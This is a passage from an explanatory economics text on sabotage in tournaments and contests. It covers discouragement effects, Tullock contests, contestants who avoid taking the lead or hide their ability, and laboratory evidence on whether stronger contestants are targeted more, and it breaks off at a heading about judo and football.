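The strongest contestant may work less if they know they are the main target. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe this discouragement effect, in which contestants put less effort into their own work because they expect sabotage. According to *Sabotage in team contests*, most existing results point the same way. But Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found that lobbyists who can sabotage one another may lobby harder than they would if sabotage were impossible. The results differ because sabotage can either raise or lower what one more unit of effort is worth to the victim.

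### When the damage is additive

Suppose each unit of effort yields one unit of output. In the interior equilibrium of Münster's model, a contestant then keeps working until

V · g = γᵢ · C′(xᵢ)

The left side is the prize, V, times g, the increase in the chance of winning from one more unit of output. On the right, C′(xᵢ) is the basic cost of another unit of effort for someone who already does xᵢ units, and γᵢ is the contestant's own cost factor. The damage from sabotage appears on neither side, and g is the same for heavily and lightly sabotaged contestants because everyone is equally likely to win.

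Sabotage can still affect effort by changing how close the contest is. Suppose each of two contestants has luck that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14.1 units of output. A favourite who leads by 20 units wins about 84 per cent of the time, and another unit of output raises that chance by 1.2 percentage points. If the opponent's sabotage wipes out the lead, another unit raises the chance by 2 points. The favourite then has more reason to work, because an extra unit is more likely to decide a close contest than a lopsided one.

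With three contestants, the effect can go the other way. In the earlier example with a prize of 600, the two able contestants each do 12 units of work, but would do about 12.7 if sabotage were impossible, according to a calculation from Münster's model. The weaker contestant does 6 units, compared with about 4.5 without sabotage. Without sabotage, the weaker contestant is usually far behind, so an able contestant who overtakes the other able one normally wins. When sabotage has brought all three level, a contestant who overtakes one rival is more likely to lose to the other. The able contestants therefore hold back, but only by about 5 per cent, and they would do so even if they didn't mind losing output to sabotage.

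### When the damage is proportional

Sabotage that destroys a fixed share of the victim's output directly discourages effort if luck adds or subtracts a fixed amount, as in Münster's model, because each further unit of effort then counts for less. Suppose another unit of output is worth 12 to a contestant, and saboteurs destroy 20 per cent of whatever the contestant produces. Another unit of effort is then worth only 9.6. If the burden of the next unit equals the number of units already done, the contestant stops at 9.6 units instead of 12, as long as the contest stays equally close.

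The effect is different if each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's effective effort, meaning effort adjusted for ability and damage. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. It resembles a lottery in which contestants buy tickets with effective effort. If a is a contestant's own effective effort and b is that of all rivals together, the contestant's chance of winning is

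p = a / (a + b)

Someone who works 1 per cent more raises a by 1 per cent, whatever share of it the saboteurs destroy, and this raises p by p(1 − p) percentage points. One more unit of effort therefore raises the chance of winning by p(1 − p)/e, where e is the effort so far. The contestant stops when this gain, multiplied by the prize, equals the cost of a unit of effort, c. Rearranging gives

e = V · p(1 − p) / c

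*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) finds the same result for two contestants who can cheat to make their effort more effective. Both work equally hard, and they work hardest when neither has an advantage. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) likewise finds that both contestants in the simple two-person version work less as the gap in ability grows. In a variant, the weaker contestant works harder as the gap grows, up to a point.

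The table below applies the formula to a favourite with an 80 per cent chance of beating a single rival. The prize is 100 and a unit of effort costs 1. The figures are calculated from invented values, and the rival's payoff leaves out the cost of sabotage.

| Share of the favourite's output destroyed | Favourite's chance | Effort of each contestant | Favourite's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
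| None | 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 50% | 67% | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 75% | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 87.5% | 33% | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 93.75% | 20% | 16 | 4 | 64 |

Sabotage that cuts the favourite's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 raises their effort by 56 per cent, from 16 to 25. A further cut, from 0.5 to one third, lowers effort by 11 per cent. This favourite works less than they would without sabotage only if the rival destroys more than about 94 per cent of their output. A narrow favourite is easier to discourage. Someone who starts with a chance of 0.6 works less once the rival destroys more than about 56 per cent of their output, and someone who starts with an even chance works less after any damage.

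The extra work does not make up for the damage. When the favourite does 25 units of work but sabotage destroys three quarters of the result, 6.25 units remain, compared with 16 without sabotage. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the favourite had worked less.

In a contest with many entrants, even the strongest may start with less than a 50 per cent chance of winning. If so, any drop in that chance reduces the contestant's effort. The formula still applies because only the rivals' combined effective effort matters. If sabotage cuts the favourite's chance of winning from 40 to 20 per cent in a contest of five, the favourite's effort falls by a third.

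Saboteurs can also make the victim's work harder instead of destroying its results. Minchuk compares these two forms of sabotage between two equal contestants in *Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts*. Sabotage affects productive effort if it makes each further unit of effort harder, but not if it directly lowers the victim's chance of winning.

The favourite with the 80 per cent chance originally does 16 units of work at a cost of 1 each. If the rival destroys half of the favourite's output, the favourite works more, doing 22.2 units at the same cost per unit. If the rival instead doubles the cost of each unit, the favourite works less, doing 11.1 units at a cost of 2 each. In both cases, the favourite's total spending is 22.2 and the chance of winning falls to 67 per cent.

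Knowing whether damage is additive or proportional is not enough to predict its effect on effort, which also depends on how luck and output together decide the winner. Halving someone's output lowers its logarithm by the same amount at every level, so proportional damage becomes additive when we measure output in logarithms. Logarithms are the natural measure in a Tullock contest, where only the ratio between contestants' outputs counts. Giebe and Gürtler (2026) show that many contests in which effort and skill multiply are strategically equivalent to contests in which they add up. They studied skill instead of sabotage, but their result is a reason not to infer too much from the form of the damage alone.

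These calculations take the amount of sabotage as given. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* analyses a contest with proportional damage in which two contestants choose both their effort and their sabotage. Sabotage can be greater when the contestants are close in productivity, and the more productive one does not necessarily suffer more of it. A possible reason is that, under the formula for p, destroying 1 per cent of an opponent's output raises a contestant's chance of winning by about p(1 − p) percentage points, which is 0.25 of a point in an even contest and 0.16 when one side has an 80 per cent chance. This gain is the same for the favourite and the underdog. Contestants are therefore likely to sabotage each other most when they are nearly level, which is also when a one-sided loss soon lowers the victim's effort.

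An organiser who fears sabotage can also lower effort by reducing the prize. In the same model, the firm's best pay gap is smaller when sabotage is more effective and larger when it is harder to carry out. Since effort in a Tullock contest is proportional to the prize, cutting the gap by a fifth reduces effort by a fifth if the odds of winning stay the same. The cut affects everyone in the contest, including those nobody sabotages.

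Teams are a partial exception to the discouragement effect. *Sabotage in team contests* models teams whose members contribute to a total team effort at their own expense. The model has an equilibrium without sabotage in which some members leave the work to others. When sabotage is possible, there is a single equilibrium, in which this free-riding is no longer a concern and the discouragement effect disappears for some players.

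### When ability lowers the payoff

A contestant who would work just as hard under the threat of sabotage may still prefer not to enter. In Münster's interior equilibrium, everyone has the same chance of winning, so contestants' payoffs differ only because their costs do. Abler contestants have lower costs for any given amount of work, but they also do more of it.

In the earlier three-contestant example, the second effect is larger. An able contestant does 12 units of work at a total cost of 72, while the weaker contestant does 6 units at a total cost of 36, so the able contestant bears twice the cost for the same chance of winning.

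Münster's Proposition 4 gives the general condition. Let μ(x) be the output from x units of effort, and let φ(x) = C′(x)/μ′(x) be the cost of one more unit of output for someone with a cost factor of 1. In an interior equilibrium, greater productive ability lowers a contestant's payoff if

C(x) / C′(x) < φ(x) / φ′(x)

The right side is large when the cost of further output rises slowly. A contestant who becomes abler then works much harder, and their total cost of effort rises. The condition is quite mild. If each unit of effort yields one unit of output, it holds for any log-concave cost function, which roughly means one that grows more slowly than an exponential, such as the square or cube of effort. With exactly exponential costs, the two effects cancel and ability doesn't change the payoff. If costs grow faster than exponentially, an abler contestant works only slightly more and keeps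 most of the saving, so ability is an advantage again.

Similarly, if the cost function for sabotage is log-concave, contestants who are skilled at sabotage do so much more of it that they end up with lower payoffs than those who are less skilled.

This can keep able people out. Suppose a firm has three places in a promotion race, and applicants have a cost factor of either 1 or 1.5. Each could take another job worth 125 to them, and the prize and luck are the same as in the earlier example. Münster's formulas give an applicant with a cost factor of 1.5 an expected payoff of 140 from the race, but one with a cost factor of 1 only 110. The more able therefore take the other job, and only the less able apply. The firm is then certain to promote one of the less able, even though it was using the race to find the best person.

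Münster notes that a firm can always attract able contestants by paying everyone a fixed sum for taking part. In this example, the firm would have to pay at least 15 to bring able contestants up to 125. Less able contestants would also receive the 15 and end up with 155, which is 30 more than they needed to take part.

The same figures show why contestants may not want to become better at their work. If an employee could reduce her cost factor from 1.5 to 1 through free training, her payoff from the race would fall from 140 to 110. Münster argues that contestants who expect more sabotage as they improve have little reason to invest in productive skills. This would lower effort later on, even though nobody would be holding back in the race itself. The argument is weaker for training that also improves a person's prospects elsewhere, such as training for a professional qualification.

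These results hold only if sabotage removes the whole advantage of ability. A favourite who keeps part of that advantage may still do better than weaker rivals. In the table for the Tullock contest, the favourite who loses half their output has a payoff of 44.4, four times the rival's.

### Why contestants may avoid taking the lead

When a contest has several rounds, contestants may hold back early because a lead would make them a target later. Gürtler and Münster show this most clearly in their two-round game when all three contestants start level. In each round, a contestant can work to move one step forward and can also sabotage one rival to push that rival one step back. Only sabotage has a cost, which is k per act. Everyone sees the positions after the first round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins the prize, and a random draw decides ties.

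Contestants in this model have no reason to save effort because working costs them nothing. Gürtler and Münster assume that contestants work unless doing so would strictly lower their payoff. They also assume that k, the cost of sabotage, is less than one eighteenth of the prize.

The first round can be understood only by looking at the second. The table gives the contestants' expected payoffs at the start of round two if the prize is 90 and k is 3. It uses the second-round equilibria on which Gürtler and Münster base their main result.

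| Positions after round one | Payoff of whoever leads | Payoff of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All three level | 27 each | – |
| One leader, one step ahead of two level rivals | 0 | 42 each |
| One leader, two steps ahead of two level rivals | 42 | 19.5 each |
| One leader, three or more steps ahead of two level rivals | 90 | 0 |
| Two level leaders, the third contestant one step behind | 19.5 each | 42 |
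| Three contestants, each one step behind the next | 27 | 27 each |

A one-step lead is worse than no lead. Everyone works in round two, so work doesn't change the gaps between contestants. Both rivals push the leader back, which puts the leader one step behind them. The leader can push back only one of them, so the other wins. With a two-step lead, the same two attacks bring the leader level with the rivals. The leader then pushes one of them back and has an even chance against the other, worth 45 minus the 3 spent on sabotage. With a three-step lead, two attacks would still leave the leader ahead, so nobody attacks.

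Suppose nobody works or sabotages in round one. All three contestants stay level and can expect 27 each. If one of them works, that contestant moves one step ahead and gets 0. A contestant who pushes a rival back without working ties for the lead, with that rival one step behind. This position is worth 19.5, or 16.5 after subtracting 3 for the sabotage. A contestant who does both ends up one step ahead of one rival and two ahead of the other, which is worth 27, or 24 after the same deduction. Every alternative is worse than doing nothing, so nobody works in round one, even though work is free.

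Without sabotage, all three contestants would work in both rounds, produce six steps between them and expect 30 each. With sabotage, they produce three steps in round two and then destroy three, and each still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

Contestants in this model may avoid getting ahead, but they all start equally strong, so the model doesn't show a naturally able contestant holding back. The danger of sabotage is greatest for a contestant with a small lead, who would gladly take a three-step lead if one were available.

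Gürtler and Münster also extend the result to contestants of different ability, more rounds and larger fields. Contestants here choose any amount of effort and sabotage, both of which directly reduce their own payoff. If the last round has an interior equilibrium whatever happened earlier, nobody works or sabotages before that round. Sabotage in the last round gives everyone the same chance of winning, and effort and sabotage in that round reduce each contestant's payoff by an amount that doesn't depend on the earlier results. Working earlier therefore reduces a contestant's payoff and gains them nothing.

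This extension assumes that rivals can always cancel a lead completely, but the largest lead they can cancel depends on the contest. With three equally able contestants and the prize, luck and costs from Münster's example, each contestant does 12 units of work and 6 of sabotage in the last round. The two rivals together can direct 12 units of sabotage at the leader, while the leader directs 6 at them. This works out to be enough to cancel a lead of up to 9 units. A contestant who could build a larger lead with reasonable effort would have a reason to work early. Gürtler and Münster leave that case to later research.

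The two-round result holds only if there are at least three contestants. With two, Gürtler and Münster find that both work and sabotage in both rounds, since neither has to worry about two rivals choosing the same victim. The result also requires that only first place wins a prize. In the dismissal tournaments that Jack Welch favoured as head of General Electric, the worst performers had to leave the firm and the rest kept their jobs. Contestants in such a tournament may sabotage those at the bottom, so a lead offers protection. The result also requires that rivals see the interim standings.

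### An equilibrium in which everyone works

The same two-round game has another equilibrium, in which all three contestants work in round one and nobody sabotages until round two. They are still level after round one and expect 27 each, the same as when nobody works.

This is an equilibrium only if no contestant gains by falling behind. Suppose A and B work in round one and C doesn't. In the table, A and B then attack each other and C can expect 42, which is more than the 27 C would get by working. But round two could also go another way, with C attacking A, A attacking B, and B attacking A or C with equal probability. None of them can gain by changing their own choice alone. B can then expect 42, while A and C can expect only 19.5 each. If C foresees this outcome, C would rather work in round one and get 27.

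The equilibrium in which everyone works in round one therefore requires contestants to expect some sabotage against a rival who is behind. Gürtler and Münster consider this less plausible. They argue that the leader is the obvious target, and that attacking someone further back makes sense only for a contestant who is fairly sure that others will bring the leader down. If contestants always attack a rival who is ahead, the equilibrium breaks down.

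Their argument is reasonable, but it is about what people are likely to expect, and the payoffs alone can't settle it because every contestant gets 27 in both equilibria. An employer would much prefer the equilibrium in which the contestants work, and colleagues who had learned to trust one another might well reach it. The model therefore shows that fear of sabotage can stop all early work, but not that it necessarily does.

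### When contestants sabotage themselves

Contestants may do more than refuse to take the lead. In *Rational self-sabotage*, Gürtler and Münster (2013) studied a multi-stage contest in which contestants can work, sabotage their rivals or help them. They also assumed that sabotage hurts the victim psychologically as well as lowering the victim's output. Because the current leader suffers the most sabotage in the final stage, contestants help their rivals early on and even sabotage themselves.

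Contestants who end up with equal chances have a reason to fall behind only because of the psychological cost of being sabotaged. Take the three equally able contestants who each carry out 6 units of sabotage in the last round. If they enter that round level, each suffers 6 units of damage. A contestant who enters 3 units behind the other two suffers only 4, and one who enters 3 units ahead suffers 8. In every case, each contestant has a one-in-three chance of winning, makes the same effort and carries out the same amount of sabotage, so the only benefit of being behind is suffering less damage.

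Suppose each unit of damage also hurts the victim as much as losing 2 would. A contestant who falls 3 units behind then suffers 2 fewer units of damage, which saves 4. Destroying 3 units of one's own output is therefore worthwhile if doing so takes less than 4. Helping one rival gain 3 units saves only 2, because only that rival becomes a more attractive target and the helper still suffers 5 units of damage instead of 6. These figures illustrate the argument using Münster's costs and are not from the 2013 paper.

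In the simpler two-round game, a contestant would gain by stepping back even if sabotage caused no psychological harm. The rules don't allow it, but suppose a contestant could move one step back in round one at a cost of 3 while the other two stood still. That contestant would start round two one step behind two level leaders and could expect 42, or 39 after the cost, instead of 27. The gain comes from a better chance of winning. It disappears once sabotage gives everyone equal chances whatever their earlier position, and then only the wish to avoid being hurt can justify self-sabotage. That wish is easier to imagine in an office where sabotage includes bullying than where the victim loses only output.

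## When does it pay to hide strength, and when to show it?

In most of the models so far, contestants know how able their rivals are. If ability is private, a strong contestant may be able to avoid sabotage by appearing weak. Whether this helps depends on how rivals would react to the truth, since they might either sabotage the strong contestant or give up.

### Ishida's two-period model

In *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, Ishida (2012) models two employees who compete over two periods, with a separate prize in each. Each employee is either able or weak and knows only their own type, although both know how common able people are. In each period an employee can work, sabotage the other or do nothing, but doesn't have time to both work and sabotage. After the first period, each employee sees exactly what the other produced. Luck distorts the employer's view of output, and each prize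 goes to whoever appears to have produced more.

Output takes one of three main levels. An able employee who works produces h, and a weak employee who doesn't work produces l. A weak employee who works and an able one who doesn't both produce the middle level, m. Sabotage cancels the victim's work, so it lowers the output of an able employee who works from h to m, and that of a weak employee who works from m to l.

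The examples below use invented figures, with h = 5, m = 2.5 and l = 1. The difference between the two employees' luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Work costs 1 and sabotage costs 1.4. The table gives a weak employee's chance of winning a period against a rival who works.

| Weak employee's choice | Cost | Chance against an able rival | Chance against a weak rival |
|---|---|---|---|
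| Do nothing | 0 | 2% | 23% |
| Work | 1 | 11% | 50% |
| Sabotage | 1.4 | 23% | 50% |

A weak employee who sabotages instead of working gives up 1.5 units of their own output to remove 2.5 units from an able rival or 1.5 from a weak one. Sabotage therefore doubles their chance of winning against an able rival. Against a weak rival, it achieves no more than work does and leaves the employee worse off. An able employee would have to give up 2.5 units to remove at most 2.5, so they never gain by sabotaging instead of working.

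All of this depends on sabotage doing more damage to more capable people. If it removed 1.5 units from everybody, the weak employee would always prefer work to sabotage. The assumption fits sabotage that wastes a colleague's day, since a more capable employee would have produced more in that day.

### Why an able employee may slack

Suppose that 30 per cent of employees are able and that the prizes are 4 in period one and 9 in period two. An able employee who works in period one produces 5 units, which no weak employee can match, and so reveals their ability. If they do nothing, they still produce 2.5 units and look just like a weak employee who is working.

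If other able employees are also slacking, the rival produces 2.5 units in period one, whether able or weak. Working would then raise an able employee's chance of winning that period from 50 to 89 per cent. This gain is worth about 1.58, or 0.58 after subtracting the effort of working. But a weak rival who sees the able employee produce 5 units will turn to sabotage in period two, cutting the able employee's chance of winning from 89 to 77 per cent, a loss of about 1.09. The rival has a 70 per cent chance of being weak, so the expected loss is 0.76. Because this exceeds the 0.58 gain, the able employee does nothing in period one.

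A weak employee who has learned nothing from period one still thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is able. Sabotaging instead of working would then raise the employee's chance of winning by less than four percentage points. That gain is worth about 0.33, less than the extra cost of 0.4, so the employee works.

Nobody sabotages anybody in this example, yet the firm loses the able employees' work in period one. Ishida stresses this hidden loss, which comes from the mere possibility of sabotage. Even in a workplace with no sabotage, people may hold back because they fear it.

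Slacking to avoid sabotage is worthwhile for able employees only if they are fairly rare and the first prize is small. If more than about 37 per cent of employees were able, a weak employee would sabotage in period two even without evidence about the rival. If the first prize were above about 4.5, an able employee would rather work in period one and accept the sabotage later.

In Ishida's model, output doesn't carry over from one period to the next, so the able employee has no lead to lose and holds back only to hide their ability. In Gürtler and Münster's two-round game, by contrast, contestants avoid a small lead because rivals can wipe it out.

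### Why no pair of prizes makes everyone work

Suppose both employees work in period one. Each then knows the other's type, and in 42 per cent of pairs one is able and the other weak. If the able one keeps working in period two, no prize the employer sets will make the weak one work. The weak employee prefers work to doing nothing only if the prize is above about 12, but prefers sabotage to work above about 3.3 and sabotage to doing nothing above about 6.9. The weak employee therefore does nothing when the prize is below about 6.9 and sabotages when it is higher.

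So no single pair of prizes gets both employees to work in both periods for every combination of types. *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida 2006, first version) proves this more generally. The result assumes that the employer can reward only each period's ranking, can't give one employee a handicap, and must offer both the same prizes. It also requires that sabotage not be too burdensome to carry out. With these figures, the result no longer holds if sabotage is more than about two and a half times as burdensome as work.

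The employer can choose who slacks. The next table compares two ways of dividing total prize money of 13, neither of which leads to sabotage.

| | Prizes of 8, then 5 | Prizes of 4, then 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Able employee, period one | Works | Does nothing |
| Weak employee, period one | Works | Works |
| Able employee, period two | Works | Works |
| Weak employee, period two | Does nothing against an able rival, works against a weak one | Works |

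A fast track, in Ishida's terms, puts more weight on early results. The period-two prize is then too small to make sabotage worthwhile, so able employees can safely show their ability. But it is also too small to motivate a weak employee who knows that the rival is able. In the fast-track contract that Ishida derives, weak employees do nothing in period two whoever they face. Late selection, which puts more weight on late results, keeps weak employees working throughout but gives able ones a reason to slack early on.

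Ishida expects fast tracks to suit firms that depend on a few very talented people, as in software or fashion, and late selection to suit work in which every task must be done well, as in car manufacturing. In the 2006 version, he uses this to explain why Japanese firms often wait 10 to 15 years before separating future managers from their colleagues, while many American firms pick their stars early. He also quotes a Japanese saying that "a tall tree catches much wind". The explanation is plausible, but Ishida doesn't test it against data, and he cites others, such as that Japanese firms can delay promotion because their employees find it hard to move elsewhere.

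### The ratchet effect

Ishida compares the able employee's problem to the ratchet effect, in which workers produce less than they could because high output would lead their employer to expect more. Suppose a worker earns 1 per item and could make 100 a day. If doing so today would lead the firm to cut the rate to 0.8 tomorrow, the worker may prefer to make 80 every day and keep the old rate.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without labour market competition. Introducing competition almost eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, also found strong evidence that people restrict their output, in an experiment where participants did a real task for piece rates.

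In the ratchet effect the threat comes from the employer, whereas in Ishida's model it comes from a rival. The experiments therefore show that people will hide their ability by working less, but they don't show that fear of sabotage makes people do this.

Contestants can also have reason to hide their ability from rivals who cannot sabotage them. In *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information*, Münster (2009) studied contestants who meet repeatedly and can observe one another's effort. Able contestants sometimes put in little effort in an early round so that their opponents will think they are weak. As a result, total effort is lower than in two unrelated contests, and the contestants are better off. A strong contestant who slacks early may therefore want an easier contest later, even if sabotage is unlikely.

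The result on competition also matters for Ishida's model, which leaves out other employers. Ishida notes that an able employee with outside offers could work hard in the first period and then leave, which would make late selection harder to sustain. A strong contestant has less reason to hide when someone outside the contest would reward strong performance.

### Slacking and secrecy

An able employee in Ishida's model can conceal their ability only by holding back effort, because the rival sees everything they produce. If they could keep their output secret from the rival, they could conceal their ability and still work at full strength.

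Suppose the prizes are 4 in period one and 9 in period two, and an able employee can show period-one results to the employer but not to the rival. The employee's chance of winning period one is then 89 per cent instead of 50, and the rival has no new reason to sabotage them in period two. Secrecy is worth 0.58 more to the employee than slacking, and 0.76 more than working in the open. A strong contestant who can buy secrecy for less than 0.58 therefore does better to buy it than to slack.

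A contestant can hide their strength without holding back only if whoever awards the prize can see the work and rivals can't. A research team can keep its results in the laboratory until it applies for a patent. A runner in a race can't hide their position, and can hide their speed only by running more slowly. Sometimes a contestant can hide part of their strength, for example by training in private and then competing in public.

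Secrecy may also reveal strength. A weak employee in this example has nothing to fear from showing their results. If only able employees hide theirs, the rival can infer ability from the secrecy. Secrecy protects able employees only if weak employees are equally secretive, or if the rival doesn't notice that results are missing.

A firm can solve this problem by hiding each employee's output from colleagues. If it also announces the winners of both periods only at the end, two prizes of 5 are enough in this example to make everyone work in both periods without any sabotage. Weak employees then never learn that they face an able rival. Ishida's result that no prizes can prevent sabotage and keep everyone working in both periods therefore depends on visible output. *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) lists hiding interim standings among several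 known ways to reduce sabotage.

An outsider who sees little output from a strong contestant may not be able to tell whether the contestant is slacking and has produced less, or is hiding work that may become visible at the end. Low visible output is therefore weak evidence of slacking.

### When visible strength makes rivals give up

The same example also gives a reason to show strength. With a second prize of 5, a weak employee who doesn't know the rival's type works in period two. If they know the rival is able, they do nothing, because work would be unlikely to succeed and sabotage would not be worthwhile. The able employee's chance of winning then rises from 89 to 98 per cent, which is worth about 0.41.

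With a second prize of 9, the weak employee responds to the same information with sabotage, and the able employee loses 1.09. Sabotage becomes better than doing nothing at a prize of about 6.9. An able employee should therefore reveal their strength before a small contest and hide it before a large one.

In *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2022) studied the incentive to show strength in a contest without sabotage. In their model, an incumbent whose talent everyone knows faces a newcomer whose talent is private. Before the contest, the newcomer can make a costly display, such as a dazzling presentation, that reveals talent but doesn't improve performance. Both then choose how hard to work in a Tullock contest.

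More talented people have a lower cost per unit of effort. If the incumbent knows the newcomer's cost, the incumbent's effort is

x = V · c_N / (c_I + c_N)²

Here V is the prize, c_N is the newcomer's cost per unit of effort and c_I is the incumbent's. The incumbent's effort is greatest when the two are evenly matched, as in the earlier Tullock examples. The incumbent eases off against a much weaker newcomer because the contest is easy, and against a much stronger one because the contest is nearly hopeless.

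Suppose the prize is 100, and each unit of work costs a newcomer 1 if talented and 2 if not. An incumbent whose cost per unit is 1.2 does 20.7 units of work against a newcomer known to be talented and 19.5 against one known to be untalented. The talented newcomer would therefore rather pass for untalented, despite being better than this incumbent. An incumbent whose cost per unit is 1.8 does 12.8 units against a newcomer known to be talented and 13.9 against one known to be untalented, so the talented newcomer gains by being recognised.

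The talented newcomer shows off only if the incumbent's cost is higher than the geometric mean of the newcomer's two possible costs, √(1 × 2), or about 1.41. Denter and colleagues conclude that only exceptional newcomers gain by showing their strength, and that being better than the incumbent isn't enough. They illustrate this with a mystery swimmer at a high-school meet. A former Olympic champion well past his prime, such as Mark Spitz, should keep his identity secret because the others would train harder if they knew it. Michael Phelps should reveal his because the others would see little point in trying.

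The display must cost enough that an untalented newcomer won't copy it. Against the incumbent with a cost of 1.8, about 1.03 units of display are enough. They would cost an untalented newcomer 2.06, which is all that he or she would gain by passing for talented. A talented newcomer has a cost of 1.03 for the same display and gains 1.91.

Weakness is harder to prove than strength. A talented newcomer can make any display that an untalented one can, more easily, and would copy one that made the incumbent relax. A weak contestant therefore cannot prove that he or she isn't hiding strength, and a strong one can pass for weak by making no display.

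The incumbent also benefits when an exceptional newcomer shows off, because the incumbent can then save effort that would probably have been wasted. An employer may not want newcomers to show off. Denter and colleagues find that a social norm against showing off raises total effort but makes the more talented contestant less likely to win.

The newcomer can also show strength by starting work early. If early work counts for less than two thirds as much as later work, the main results stay the same. If it counts for more, a talented newcomer may also use it to accumulate effort that the incumbent must take into account, which is another way to make the incumbent give up.

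### What changes if the rival can sabotage

The incumbent in this model can respond to a newcomer's show of strength only by working more or less. The model leaves out sabotage, which is the response that leads able employees to hide their strength in Ishida's model. There, a weak employee who sees no point in working may have both the time and a reason to sabotage. A newcomer who discourages the incumbent from working may therefore still face sabotage.

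How much this matters depends on the form of sabotage. Suppose the incumbent could destroy 1 per cent of the newcomer's output. By the earlier formula for Tullock contests, this would raise the chance that an incumbent with a cost of 1.8 wins by 0.23 of a percentage point against a talented newcomer and 0.25 against an untalented one, so recognition would slightly reduce the incentive to sabotage a talented newcomer. For an incumbent with a cost of 1.2, recognition would increase that incentive from 0.23 to 0.25 of a point.

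With this form of sabotage, the advice from Denter and colleagues still holds, because when an exceptional newcomer shows off, the incumbent works less and has less reason to sabotage. In Ishida's model, abler people lose more output to the same act of sabotage, so the opposite advice can apply. A contestant deciding whether to show off therefore needs to know both how large the gap in ability is and what a discouraged rival could still do.

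The best choice can also change during a contest. In Gürtler and Münster's two-round game, rivals sabotage a leader they can still catch but not one who is out of reach. If contestants could hide their progress, the leader would have a reason to keep a small lead secret and reveal it once rivals could no longer cancel it.

Some contestants also need to impress people outside the contest. Reichert (2025), in *Contests for Perception*, models a contest in which the prize is an observer's belief in a player's ability, so a player who hid their ability would give up the prize. A firm looking for investors has a similar reason to show its results, even if it would prefer to keep them from its competitors. It may be able to show them to investors in private, but a public announcement reaches competitors too.

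## Are stronger contestants sabotaged more in practice?

A strong contestant gains little by holding back if rivals wouldn't have targeted them anyway. It is hard to check whether rivals single out the strong, because saboteurs hide what they do. Chowdhury and Gürtler found hardly any field studies outside sport. One exception they mention is Drago and Garvey's (1998) survey of Australian employees, who tended to help their colleagues less when their own pay depended on relative performance. This is evidence of rivalry in general, but it doesn't show that employees prefer to harm the best performers.

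Female satin bowerbirds judge males by their decorated nests, called bowers, and males often sabotage rivals by destroying their bowers, according to work by Borgia (1985) that Chowdhury and Gürtler cite.

### Experiments with unequal players

In a laboratory, researchers can record every act of sabotage and decide which contestants are strong. In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (2004), Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues put 90 students at the University of Bonn into groups of three that stayed together for 30 rounds. They later published the research as *Sabotage in Corporate Contests* (2007), but the figures here come from the 2004 version.

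In each round, players first decided, separately for each rival, whether to make that rival's effort more expensive. They then saw everyone's costs and chose how much effort to make, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner, with chances in proportion to effort. The winner received 1,500 Talers, the laboratory's currency, and the losers 500. Sabotaging one rival cost 5 Talers. Effort cost underdogs 40 per cent more than it cost favourites. Sabotage by both rivals also raised a player's costs by 40 per cent, so a favourite sabotaged by both rivals faced the same effort costs as an underdog whom nobody had sabotaged.

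Only one of the two versions, run with 90 more students, let players see who had sabotaged them. The table shows how often players sabotaged a given rival in the groups that mixed favourites and underdogs.

| Group | Saboteur and victim | Saboteur hidden | Saboteur revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog against the favourite | 73.7% | 55.7% |
| | Underdog against the other underdog | 66.8% | 41.8% |
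| | Favourite against an underdog | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite against the other favourite | 61.2% | 41.8% |
| | Favourite against the underdog | 54.5% | 36.3% |
| | Underdog against a favourite | 49.5% | 43.2% |

Underdogs who could choose between the favourite and the other underdog sabotaged the favourite more, by 7 percentage points when saboteurs were hidden and by 14 when they were not. Favourites who could choose between the other favourite and an underdog sabotaged the other favourite more, by about 7 points when saboteurs were hidden and about 5.5 when they were not. But each difference is based on only ten groups, and only the 14-point difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, in a one-sided test.

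Harbring and colleagues also report a larger and more significant difference. With saboteurs hidden, a lone favourite was sabotaged 73.7 per cent of the time and the underdogs 58.3 per cent. This gap exaggerates the preference for strong victims, because the favourite faced two underdogs, who sabotaged a lot, while each underdog faced one underdog and the favourite, who sabotaged less. Even if the underdogs had treated the favourite as they treated each other, 8.5 of the 15 percentage points would have remained.

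The choice of victim also makes little financial sense. Players who cared only about money should have sabotaged both rivals, because sabotage cost only 5 Talers and the prize spread was 1,000. If they sabotaged only one, they should have chosen the weaker, because sabotage in this design raises the victim's costs by a percentage and so adds more to costs that are already high. By the paper's formulas, if nobody has been sabotaged yet and all players then choose their most profitable effort, an underdog gains about 21 Talers from sabotaging the favourite and 29 from sabotaging the other underdog, before paying the 5. The players leaned towards the favourite anyway, perhaps because they took the strongest player to be the natural target without working out what each act would earn them.

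The instructions in this experiment never used the word "sabotage". Players gave each rival an "A" or a "B", which set the rival's cost level. Such neutral wording probably raises the amount of sabotage, since Harbring and Irlenbusch found in another laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, that people sabotaged less when the instructions used the word. It is less clear why neutral wording would make people prefer to sabotage strong rivals.

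In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had participants do a real task and compared pairs that stayed together with pairs that changed after each tournament. People in fixed pairs chose sabotage less often, but when they did, they sabotaged more and far less effectively. Performance was also lower in fixed pairs because less able participants did badly, perhaps because they gave up once they knew they faced a better opponent. The comparison does not show whether the weaker player in a pair sabotages more than the stronger, so it is better evidence about repeated rivalry than about strength.

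### Penalties in judo and fouls in football

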